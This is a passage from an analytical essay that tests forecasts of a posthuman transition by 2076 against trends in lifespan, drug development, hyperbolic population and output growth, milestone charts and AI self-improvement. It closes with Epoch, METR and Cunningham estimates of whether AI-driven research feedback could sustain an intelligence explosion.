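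A complete wiring map would still not be enough to emulate a brain. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for forty years and can model some of its behaviour, but nobody has produced a validated emulation. The map omits much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and many different values for these missing factors can produce similar activity. Researchers have already run greatly simplified simulations approaching the scale of a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. Faster computers alone will therefore not bring emulation much closer.

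The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* suggests that human emulation is probably a few decades away, which could easily be before 2076. This estimate is an informed judgement about whether scientists will solve the remaining problems, and the curves above, which run from 2059 to 2204, can't confirm it.

### Cheaper sequencing and dearer drugs

Drug development shows that inputs can improve exponentially while the outcome gets worse. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. Over a longer period, chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many candidate molecules per year, and laboratories automated their testing.

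In *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012), Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved by American regulators per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. They blamed it partly on cautious regulators, careless spending and competition from old medicines, since a new ulcer drug, for example, has to beat excellent ones that are already cheap. They also suspected that companies had put too much faith in testing huge numbers of molecules against single biological targets. Companies had become much better at the steps they could automate, but those steps did not determine whether a drug worked in patients.

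The decline stopped around 2010. In *Breaking Eroom's Law*, Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had risen since then, and they attributed much of the rise to better information about the causes of disease. Cheap sequencing helped provide that information. Minikel and colleagues (2024) found that drugs supported by genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials as those without it. Better tools eventually improved drug development, but after a long delay and by a much smaller factor than the tools themselves had improved. American regulators approved about as many new drugs in 2024 (50) as in 1996 (53).

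Eroom's law may understate medical progress because a count of new drugs gives a cure for hepatitis C the same weight as a slightly better antihistamine. Life expectancy avoids that problem because it measures only survival. Gains in life expectancy slowed during the same decades that sequencing costs collapsed.

### From a discovery to a changed population

Even a treatment that worked would need years to reach most people. An industry study of drug trials between 2011 and 2020 found that successful drugs took about ten and a half years to go from first human trial to approval, and that only about 8 per cent of candidates were approved. Drugs for ageing could take longer, because their makers have to wait to see whether healthy people stay healthy.

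Then people have to get the treatment. Doctors had effective drug combinations against HIV by 1996, and activists, governments and charities made extraordinary efforts to spread them. In 2024, 28 years later, about 77 per cent of people with HIV were receiving treatment. If an anti-ageing drug followed the same path, it would have to enter human trials by about 2037 to reach three-quarters of the world by 2076. It would also have to cut the death rates of the very old about seventyfold. A faster path is possible. Drug makers developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year, and about two years later more than five billion people had received one. However, they had a known target and could see within months whether the vaccines worked.

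Genetic enhancement would also take effect slowly, because enhanced children have to grow up. At about 130 million births a year, even enhancing every child born from 2045 onwards would reach only about 40 per cent of the population by 2076. Actual uptake would probably be far lower, since IVF still accounts for under 3 per cent of American births nearly fifty years after the first IVF baby was born. Brain emulation would largely avoid these delays, because once one emulation worked, people could copy it as fast as they could build computers to run it.

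### The appeal to a breakthrough

Defenders of the posthuman forecast can reply that all of these trends come from a world in which nobody had slowed human ageing, so they can't show what would happen if someone did. The biologist Aubrey de Grey takes this view in *Escape Velocity* (2004), where he rejects some experts' claim that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, by perhaps 30 per cent. He agrees with the bioethicist Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones. The title refers to the point at which treatments improve so quickly that people's remaining life expectancy grows as they get older. Treatments would then have to add about a year of life every year, roughly four times the pace that Oeppen and Vaupel found.

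Trends do break. Anyone who extended Eroom's law in 2010 was soon wrong. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, when new machines replaced the old method, and no one could have predicted this from the curve up to 2007. A treatment that stopped the risk of death from rising with age could also break the trend in life expectancy, which might then pass 500 within a few years.

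But a forecaster who relies on such a treatment is no longer extrapolating. The measured trend in lifespan reaches about 100 years by 2076, so anyone who expects 500 needs reasons to think that the treatment is possible and that someone will find it in time. The results in worms and mice are such reasons, and so is the prospect of AI speeding up biology. These have to be judged on their own merits. The smooth curves for computing and sequencing add little to them unless someone can show how cheaper computation or sequencing leads to longer lives. Kording (2011), in *Of Toasters and Molecular Ticker Tapes*, thought that molecular tools might improve even faster than computers, and expected that neuroscientists would then find it harder to interpret their data than to collect it.

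Lifespan forecasters are already divided in this way. The Social Security Administration's *Literature Review of Long-Term Mortality Projections* finds that those who extend the international trend expect faster gains than many of their colleagues, while those who expect large medical breakthroughs forecast far larger gains than anyone else. Extending the trend could not produce a life expectancy of 500 by 2076.

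## Faster-than-exponential growth in population and output

Extending recent trends could underestimate the future if growth itself speeds up over time. Somebody who extended the growth of the Middle Ages would have missed the Industrial Revolution, and a forecaster who extends the twentieth century might make the same mistake. The online essay *Hyperbolic growth* shows this speeding up by listing how long the world economy took to double, using estimates by the economist Brad DeLong:

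| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

Under exponential growth, every doubling of world output would have taken the same time. In 1975 it would have been reasonable to expect the next doubling to take about ten years, but it took 20. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reports that output doubled again between 2000 and 2019. If doublings keep taking about 20 years, the economy will be roughly six times larger in 2076, but it could be thousands of times larger if they start getting shorter again.

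### How acceleration leads to infinity

Dividing the growth formula X′ = gX^φ by X gives the growth rate:

X′/X = gX^(φ−1)

This rate is constant when φ is 1 and rises with X when φ is above 1. Dividing the original formula by X^φ instead, and integrating over time, gives

1/X^(φ−1) = 1/X₀^(φ−1) − (φ − 1)gt

The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at

t* = 1 / ((φ − 1)gX₀^(φ−1))

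Suppose that a quantity X, such as population or output, increases at a rate proportional to X^φ. If φ is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and X reaches a singularity. The date depends heavily on the exact value of φ. If X starts at 1 and grows at first by 2 per cent a year, it reaches infinity after 50 years if φ is 2, after 100 years if φ is 1.5 and after 500 years if φ is 1.1.

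### More people, more ideas

The economist Michael Kremer proposed the best-known explanation for such growth in 1993. In Sandberg's summary, Kremer assumes that population grows until output per person falls to subsistence level, so better technology produces more people instead of richer ones. He also assumes that technology improves faster when there are more people to have ideas:

A′/A = BL

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of people and B is a constant. Because resources such as land are limited, doubling the population without improving technology less than doubles output. If α measures how strongly this holds output back, then keeping everyone at subsistence level requires

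L′/L = ((1 − α)/α) × A′/A

With α at one third, for example, each 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 2 per cent more people. Combining the two equations gives

L′ = B((1 − α)/α)L²

This is the growth formula with φ equal to 2, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

Growth can accelerate even when people live above subsistence level. In one of Roodman's examples, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, investment raises all four to two units. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used twice as efficiently, produce four times the output. The next generation can then invest four times as much, which raises each input from two units to six and output ninefold, to 36. Roodman points out that Robert Solow's standard model of growth avoids this acceleration by assuming that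 technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society can spend on research. Constant exponential growth is therefore an assumption too, and Roodman thinks it is harder to justify than acceleration.

However, extra output no longer produces extra people, as Kremer's loop requires, because in most of the world women now have fewer children as living standards rise. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs an exponentially growing population, and growth accelerates only if higher output also makes the population grow faster. On this account, it is unsurprising that growth has not sped up since 1880. Population growth is slowing and may turn into the decline that Jones modelled, so the loop could start again only if something else, such as machines, replaced the missing researchers.

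### Infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast came from three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that humans are different because they can communicate and so cooperate against nature, which would make growth faster as numbers rise. Their best fit was

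N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. This corresponds to a φ of about 2.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's later theory. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero at 2026.87, in the middle of November 2026, and the population becomes infinite. The margin of error was 5.5 years either way. They chose Friday the 13th as a joke, since it was also von Foerster's birthday.

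The formula fitted the historical estimates to within about 7 per cent on average. Von Foerster and his colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used it to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Its later performance was much worse:

| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
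| 2000 | 6.88 billion | about 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | about 7.8 billion | 14% |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | about 8.3 billion | infinite |

World population stayed slightly above the forecast for more than thirty years, and fell behind it only in the mid-1990s. Two of the follow-ups in *Science*, listed in Umpleby's *Papers on World Population*, were James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). But Roodman notes that the growth rate had peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1968, and hyperbolic growth requires a rate that keeps rising. The forecast therefore continued to look accurate for over 25 years after hyperbolic growth had ended.

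The formula was bound to fail well before its final date because people cannot reproduce fast enough. Even in the countries with the highest birth rates, about five babies are born each year for every hundred people, so births alone could not make a population grow by 14 per cent a year. The formula has the population doubling from 500 billion to a trillion in about nine weeks, which is much shorter than a pregnancy. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes the milder point that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility.

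Von Foerster and his colleagues did not expect the population to become infinite either. They wanted society to control its population by reducing the average family to just over two children. The world average has since fallen to a little over two children per woman, without a global authority enforcing it.

### When the pattern ended

Yakovenko (2025) returned to the question in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, using data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line towards zero when φ is 2. He found that growth was roughly exponential until 3000 BC, with a doubling time of about 1,900 years, and then gradually sped up. Around 1700 it became much faster, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to the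 population.

Yakovenko's curve for the period before 1700 reaches infinity in 3130, while his curve for 1700 to 2000 reaches it in 2030. An observer in 1700 with his data and method would therefore have predicted a date 1,100 years later than the second curve gives. That contradicts the claim that Elizabeth I could have predicted the date to within 110 years. The apparent singularity near 2026 depends on growth since 1700.

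Yakovenko dates the end of hyperbolic growth to about 2000, when his plot bends away from the straight line. It probably began to end earlier. By his own figures, the hyperbolic curve gives 8.5 billion people for 2000, about 40 per cent too many, and the growth rate had already been falling for three decades. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, puts the end at 1950. He divides history into three hyperbolic periods (10,000–500 BC, AD 500–1200 and AD 1400–1950) separated by transitions. Nielsen and Yakovenko disagree about whether growth was exponential or hyperbolic for thousands of years, but they agree that the modern hyperbolic period is over.

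Yakovenko also predicts that population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. The UN estimates that population is already above 8.23 billion, though the World Bank figures he used are slightly lower. The predicted decline would require about 75 million more deaths than births every year, but only about 60 million people now die each year. This makes the forecast very implausible, even though the same curve describes the past three centuries well.

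A population of more than a trillion is one of Bostrom's criteria for a posthuman condition. By von Foerster's formula, the world would reach a trillion people around 10 September 2026. The actual population still has to grow about 120-fold, or almost seven doublings. This would take about 230 years at the record growth rate of 1968, and more than 500 at today's rate of below 1 per cent. To reach a trillion by 2076, the population would have to grow by about 10 per cent a year. The UN's projected peak of 10.3 billion is about 1 per cent of a trillion, so this criterion cannot be met by 2076 unless software minds count as persons.

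### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson describes the same history as a series of jumps between exponential growth rates. In his account, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years under industry. Each new mode of production starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows so much faster than the rest that it eventually becomes the largest part, and the whole economy then grows at its rate.

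In 1998, Hanson suggested in *Long-Run Growth Trends* that another growth mode might begin within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of 19 per cent a year. He estimated the timing by assuming that each mode lasts for a similar amount of growth rather than a similar number of years, so faster modes end sooner.

More than half of those 50 years have passed, and the world economy takes slightly longer to double than it did in 1975. A new mode would be invisible in world totals while it was small, so this does not refute Hanson. But his forecast rests on only two earlier jumps, one of roughly 250-fold and one of 60-fold. They show that such jumps are possible, but they aren't enough to predict reliably whether there will be a third, or its size or date.

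### Roodman's model

Roodman's own model keeps smooth acceleration but adds chance. It covers the value of the world's annual output since 10,000 BC, when he puts it at $1.6 billion (four million people living on $400 each). By 2019 output had reached $73.6 trillion. In the model, the growth rate tends to rise with output, and random shocks push output up or down. A plague or a war therefore has lasting effects, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. His estimate of how strongly growth responds to output corresponds to a φ of about 1.55.

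He then simulated thousands of alternative histories. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BC, while in some others it still had not done so by AD 5000. When the model starts from actual output in 2019, its median year for infinite output is 2047. Roodman's 95 per cent confidence range for that median is 16 years either way, so the whole range falls before 2076. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* adds that the model gives a 50 per cent chance of growth reaching 30 per cent a year by 2043. An economy growing that fast would double about every two and a half years, and could plausibly meet Bostrom's catch-all criterion of a comparably profound change.

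*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives 2047. Roodman offers the model as an "outside view" based on the broad historical record. He uses it to challenge the more detailed "inside view" that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less as populations stop growing and poor countries catch up.

These results make the forecast look more certain than it is. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹. That figure accounts for random shocks but not for the possibility that the model is wrong.

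Roodman tested this by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking where the next figure fell in the predicted range. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations. The four figures since 1990 were all on the low side. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random, so it seems to have missed both the Industrial Revolution and the recent slowdown.

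The predicted date has also moved later. A fit to data up to 1970 puts the explosion in 2010, while fits to data up to 1990 and 2010 put it in 2022 and 2038. A simplified version of the trend without shocks reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would have required growth of about 11 per cent a year from 2019. Growth since then has averaged about 3 per cent.

Other hyperbolic fits have already failed. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, mention one that predicted a singularity in output per person in 2005. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that world output rose roughly with the square of population, but only until 1973. According to *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015), world output followed a hyperbola until about 1955, and its growth has since been close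 to exponential.

### The quality of the ancient data

All these models rely on figures for times when hardly anyone counted people, let alone output. Some censuses survive from ancient China and Rome, but for most places historians have to work from indirect evidence. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population atlas is the usual source, admitted half-jokingly that they occasionally made numbers up.

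Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, finds very little evidence that growth was hyperbolic over the long run. He calls most premodern data "extremely unreliable" and traces Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to a single source. He accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution. But a one-off change fits the data at least as well as a long acceleration does, and a one-off change gives no reason to expect another. From 5000 BC until a century or two before the Industrial Revolution, an exponential fits the usual figures better than a hyperbola with φ equal to 2.

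Output estimates do not provide evidence independent of the population estimates. Before about 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so researchers estimate output from that period largely by multiplying population by a fixed income per person. If the ancient population figures are wrong, the output figures are wrong too.

Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether φ is 2, although any value above 1 leads to a singularity. He also argued that Hanson's jumps don't remove the problem, because if the next mode doubled output every few days, another jump could follow almost immediately and the series would still grow towards infinity. But he granted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and he put "significant weight" on all of them being in the past.

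Roodman argues that even a small chance that the hyperbolic model is right should raise our estimate of the odds of extreme outcomes. This is a sound reason not to dismiss an economic explosion by 2076, but it is a much weaker claim than the model's prediction that one is nearly certain. The data are too poor to settle how likely the model is to be right, so that estimate depends on judgement.

### Milestone charts

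Some futurists look at events instead of quantities. They list the major milestones in the history of the universe and life, measure the gaps between them, and find that the gaps shrink towards the present. One list, which combines work by Modis and Kurzweil, has 27 entries. It begins with the origin of the Milky Way and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Another, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, has 20. Bellina and colleagues give these formulas for the number of milestones per year:

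Modis and Kurzweil: 2.054 / (2029 − t)

Panov: 1.886 / (2027 − t)

The trends in both lists of milestones reach infinity within the next three years. The two lists agree strikingly well with each other and roughly with von Foerster's population curve. But the way people choose milestones can produce the same result even if important events happen at a steady pace.

We know far more about recent events than ancient ones, and we divide the recent past more finely. The Modis–Kurzweil list has two entries for the period since the Second World War but only one for the invention of agriculture, which took thousands of years and happened separately in several parts of the world. The list contains about three milestones for every tenfold increase in age.

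Suppose a person compiles a list by that rule, with three milestones from 10 to 100 years ago, three from 100 to 1,000 years ago, and so on. Each step back covers ten times as many years, so its milestones are ten times as sparse. The rate of milestones is then inversely proportional to the time before the present, so it follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity on the day the person writes the list. Someone who followed the same rule in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Combining several people's lists does not help much if they all lived at about the same time.

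This bias may not explain the whole pattern. All life on Earth was single-celled for a very long time, and cultures change faster than species evolve. But the charts can't separate real acceleration from the effect of hindsight. Patents allow a fairer comparison because officials count them when they grant them, so nobody has to decide later which ones mattered. Bellina and colleagues find that American patents have grown exponentially since 1900, with no sign of a singularity.

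The first formula also implies that between four and five milestones, each comparable with the Industrial Revolution, should have occurred between 2000 and the start of 2026. This is hard to check, because people could disagree about whether smartphones, gene editing and AI qualify, and there is no agreed measure to settle it.

### What infinity means in a formula

A finite-time singularity can be interpreted as a sign that the model will fail. Continuous formulas treat growth as happening at every instant, but babies, factories and discoveries take time. Bellina and colleagues show that models which advance in steps never reach infinity at a finite date. Take the earlier example in which φ is 2 and infinity arrives at year 50. If the quantity grows once a year instead of continuously, it is only about 18 in year 50 but about 575 by year 55. Removing the infinity therefore delays the explosion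 slightly but does not prevent it. Preventing it takes something else, such as a shortage of resources or a fall in birth rates, and the formula cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

Other writers take the singularity as a warning that the system is about to change. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, whom both Sandberg and Roodman quote, write that singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Some physical systems behave this way. Yakovenko describes crystals whose response to an electric field appears to head for infinity as they approach a certain temperature, where their structure does change. In some other materials, the response stops heading for infinity shortly before that point. Physicists can find out which will happen by repeating the experiment, but nobody can do that with human history.

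Population growth has come closest to its predicted date. After accelerating for more than half a century, it began a long slowdown in 1968, so in a sense the singularity correctly signalled a transition. But the transition began almost sixty years before the date in the formula, and it moved humanity away from a path to a population of a trillion.

A singularity in output would not indicate the direction of change either. When Roodman added natural resources to a simulated economy, its explosive growth used them up and output collapsed. He thinks the main lesson of the models is that the world economy is unstable and might spike or plunge, with AI the most plausible cause of a spike. DeLong (2013) argues in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* that the great change already happened, during the long nineteenth century, and that we may never see another as profound and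 as fast.

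## Whether artificial intelligence would speed up the transition

Machines that could do research would weaken many of the obstacles described so far. They could make up for a shortage of human researchers, keep chips improving even as each improvement gets harder, and perhaps find a treatment for ageing that trends in life expectancy would not predict. This is the strongest case for a posthuman transition by 2076. It depends on how fast AI can improve, especially once it helps improve itself, and on whether very capable machines would bring about a posthuman condition.

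### The intelligence explosion

In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), restates the argument with explicit premises. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

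1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as nuclear war, active prevention or a loss of interest. The AI pauses of 2026 were small examples of defeaters.

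Chalmers supports the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine that engineers could in principle emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight. These are good reasons to think AI is possible, but they don't show when it will arrive. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so a person could accept all three premises and not expect superintelligence until 2250. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

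He also describes a "speed explosion", which turns an ordinary exponential trend into a singularity. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and that machines take over the design. The first doubling takes them two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. The total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Faster thinking can keep shortening each doubling of computing power only if thinking is the only part of the process that takes time. If building a chip factory takes three years however fast its designers think, each doubling takes at least three years, and growth is no faster than exponential.

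### What happens if each improvement is harder

Good's argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better. Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as intelligent as the original. But if each gain is only nine-tenths as large as the one before (10 per cent, then 9, then 8.1), intelligence never exceeds about 2.7 times its starting level.

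In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) expects gains to shrink. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first, and cites the eighteenfold fall in research productivity behind Moore's law. He also finds Chalmers's evidence weak. Chalmers points out that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing yet designed no computers.

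Thorstad is just as critical of a model in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. The model works only if intelligence stays easy to improve throughout. Bostrom suggests, for example, that programmers could quickly make the first brain emulation more efficient, or that an AI system could learn from a larger library. Thorstad accepts that such improvements would happen, but sees no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce superintelligence.

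His most interesting objection is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. However, whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with each additional 400 points multiplying a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in those odds.

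Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, raises related objections in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017). He argues that speed is not the same as intelligence, since a dog that thought much faster would still be unlikely to play chess. He also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving at it. And for some problems, the work doubles with each item added, so a computer twice as fast can handle only one more item.

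Walsh argues that a dog wouldn't learn to play chess by thinking faster. This is a good reply to the idea that speed alone would produce superintelligence, but a researcher who thought a hundred times faster would still get through much more research. Walsh also argues that being intelligent doesn't imply being able to improve intelligence, a claim weakened by the fact that AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. The hardest computational problems matter less than Walsh suggests, because engineers can usually manage with approximate solutions.

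Falling research productivity is a more serious objection. Thorstad says that replacing human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the problem. That is true for a fixed amount of research, but better AI systems could also do more research, and progress would still accelerate if the amount of research grew fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty. Whether it would is an empirical question. Thorstad is also attacking a stronger claim than the posthuman forecast depends on. Bostrom's cognitive criterion requires minds two standard deviations above the best human, a much smaller gap than the one between a human and a mouse.

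### How fast AI is improving

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch reports that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. But it has since risen at a fairly steady 14 to 16 points a year, and an intelligence explosion would require the pace to keep increasing.

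The exponential argument has always lacked a way to convert computing power into intelligence, and the ECI has come closest so far to providing one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Epoch's data that multiplying the computing used in training by *x* adds about 6.5 × ln(*x*) points to a model's ECI score, so a tenfold increase adds about 15 points. The relationship has held across many orders of magnitude.

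It also explains most of the recent trend without any self-improvement. The computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these have the same effect as increasing computing 12- to 15-fold a year, which should add 16 to 18 points to the ECI annually. If computing stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the ECI would rise by only about seven points a year. Its steady rise therefore depends on supplies of chips, electricity and money growing at a pace that cannot continue for decades.

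METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March, reached "at least 16 hours".

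METR considers measurements of time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks. When a model can do almost everything in a test, the test gives a lower limit on its ability but can't distinguish it from a much better model. Even the shorter horizons depend on statistical choices, and a correction in March 2026 reduced some recent ones by up to 20 per cent. *Time Horizon 1.1* found a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, while several later estimates were closer to four months. At four months per doubling, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working year of about 2,000 hours in a little over two years. But nobody has tested models on enough tasks of that length to know whether the trend continues that far.

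### AI that does AI research

AI companies have begun to publish measures of how much their systems contribute to their own development. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude was still under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

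OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. But the chart measures computing use, and researchers might get much less value from the last $100 than from the first.

AI can take over a large share of the work without speeding it up much. Suppose the 26 per cent of work led by Claude took no time, while the rest took as long as before. If all the work had to happen in sequence, the whole process would run only about 35 per cent faster. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, which reports on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic judged the model "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. Opus 5 also fell short of the company's threshold for a dramatic acceleration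 caused by AI.

Outside tests also suggest that AI models still make limited progress without human help. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that METR estimated the human work at about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of speed-up. METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version, and they made only small contributions.

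*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI research agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot can quickly clear the low branches, but that doesn't mean it will soon reach the top of the tree. The agent's early success may therefore overstate how much it will speed up later research. However, AI models have improved quickly enough that a more capable agent is likely to arrive next year.

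### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues give the most careful answer so far to whether these contributions could set off an intelligence explosion. They ask whether AI could produce a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing stay the same. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because people use it for everything from ordinary feedback to complete automation.

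In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort that improves algorithms. Progress accelerates if

a × b × c > 1

where each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another:

- *a* is how much extra research effort improves algorithms, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find;
- *b* is how much more capable AI adds to research effort;
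- *c* is how much better algorithms add to capability.

Good in effect assumes that the product exceeds 1 once machines can do all the research, but it might not, because *a* could be very small.

Cunningham and colleagues set *a* at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* at 6.5, based on the relationship between computing and the ECI. The product then exceeds 1 if *b* is more than about 0.15, meaning that a model one ECI point better raises research effort by more than about 15 per cent. A 15 per cent increase in research effort improves algorithms by about 15 per cent, which adds roughly one more point, so each point of progress leads to the next.

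Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on *b*, so they make a rough estimate. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. This works out at a productivity gain of about 9 per cent per point, which Cunningham and colleagues think is probably too high. To reach their threshold, AI would have had to make researchers more than ten times as productive over those 16 points. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be strengthening.

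That conclusion depends heavily on a few uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates of algorithmic progress and productivity, and putting them into the same formula gives a wide range:

| Estimate used | Result |
|---|---|
| Algorithms improve 2.5 times a year | Each ECI point must add 18% to research effort |
| Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Each point must add 15% |
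| Algorithms improve 10 times a year | Each point must add 7% |
| AI makes researchers 4 times as productive | Each point has added 9% |
| AI makes them twice as productive | Each point has added 4% |
| AI makes them 1.4 times as productive | Each point has added 2% |

The feedback is already strong enough if algorithms improve tenfold a year and the fourfold gain is real, but that combination is probably too optimistic. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding rose a hundredfold in six months. If so, each unit of effort would achieve less, which would raise the threshold again.

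In a 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 study, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing (computing adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

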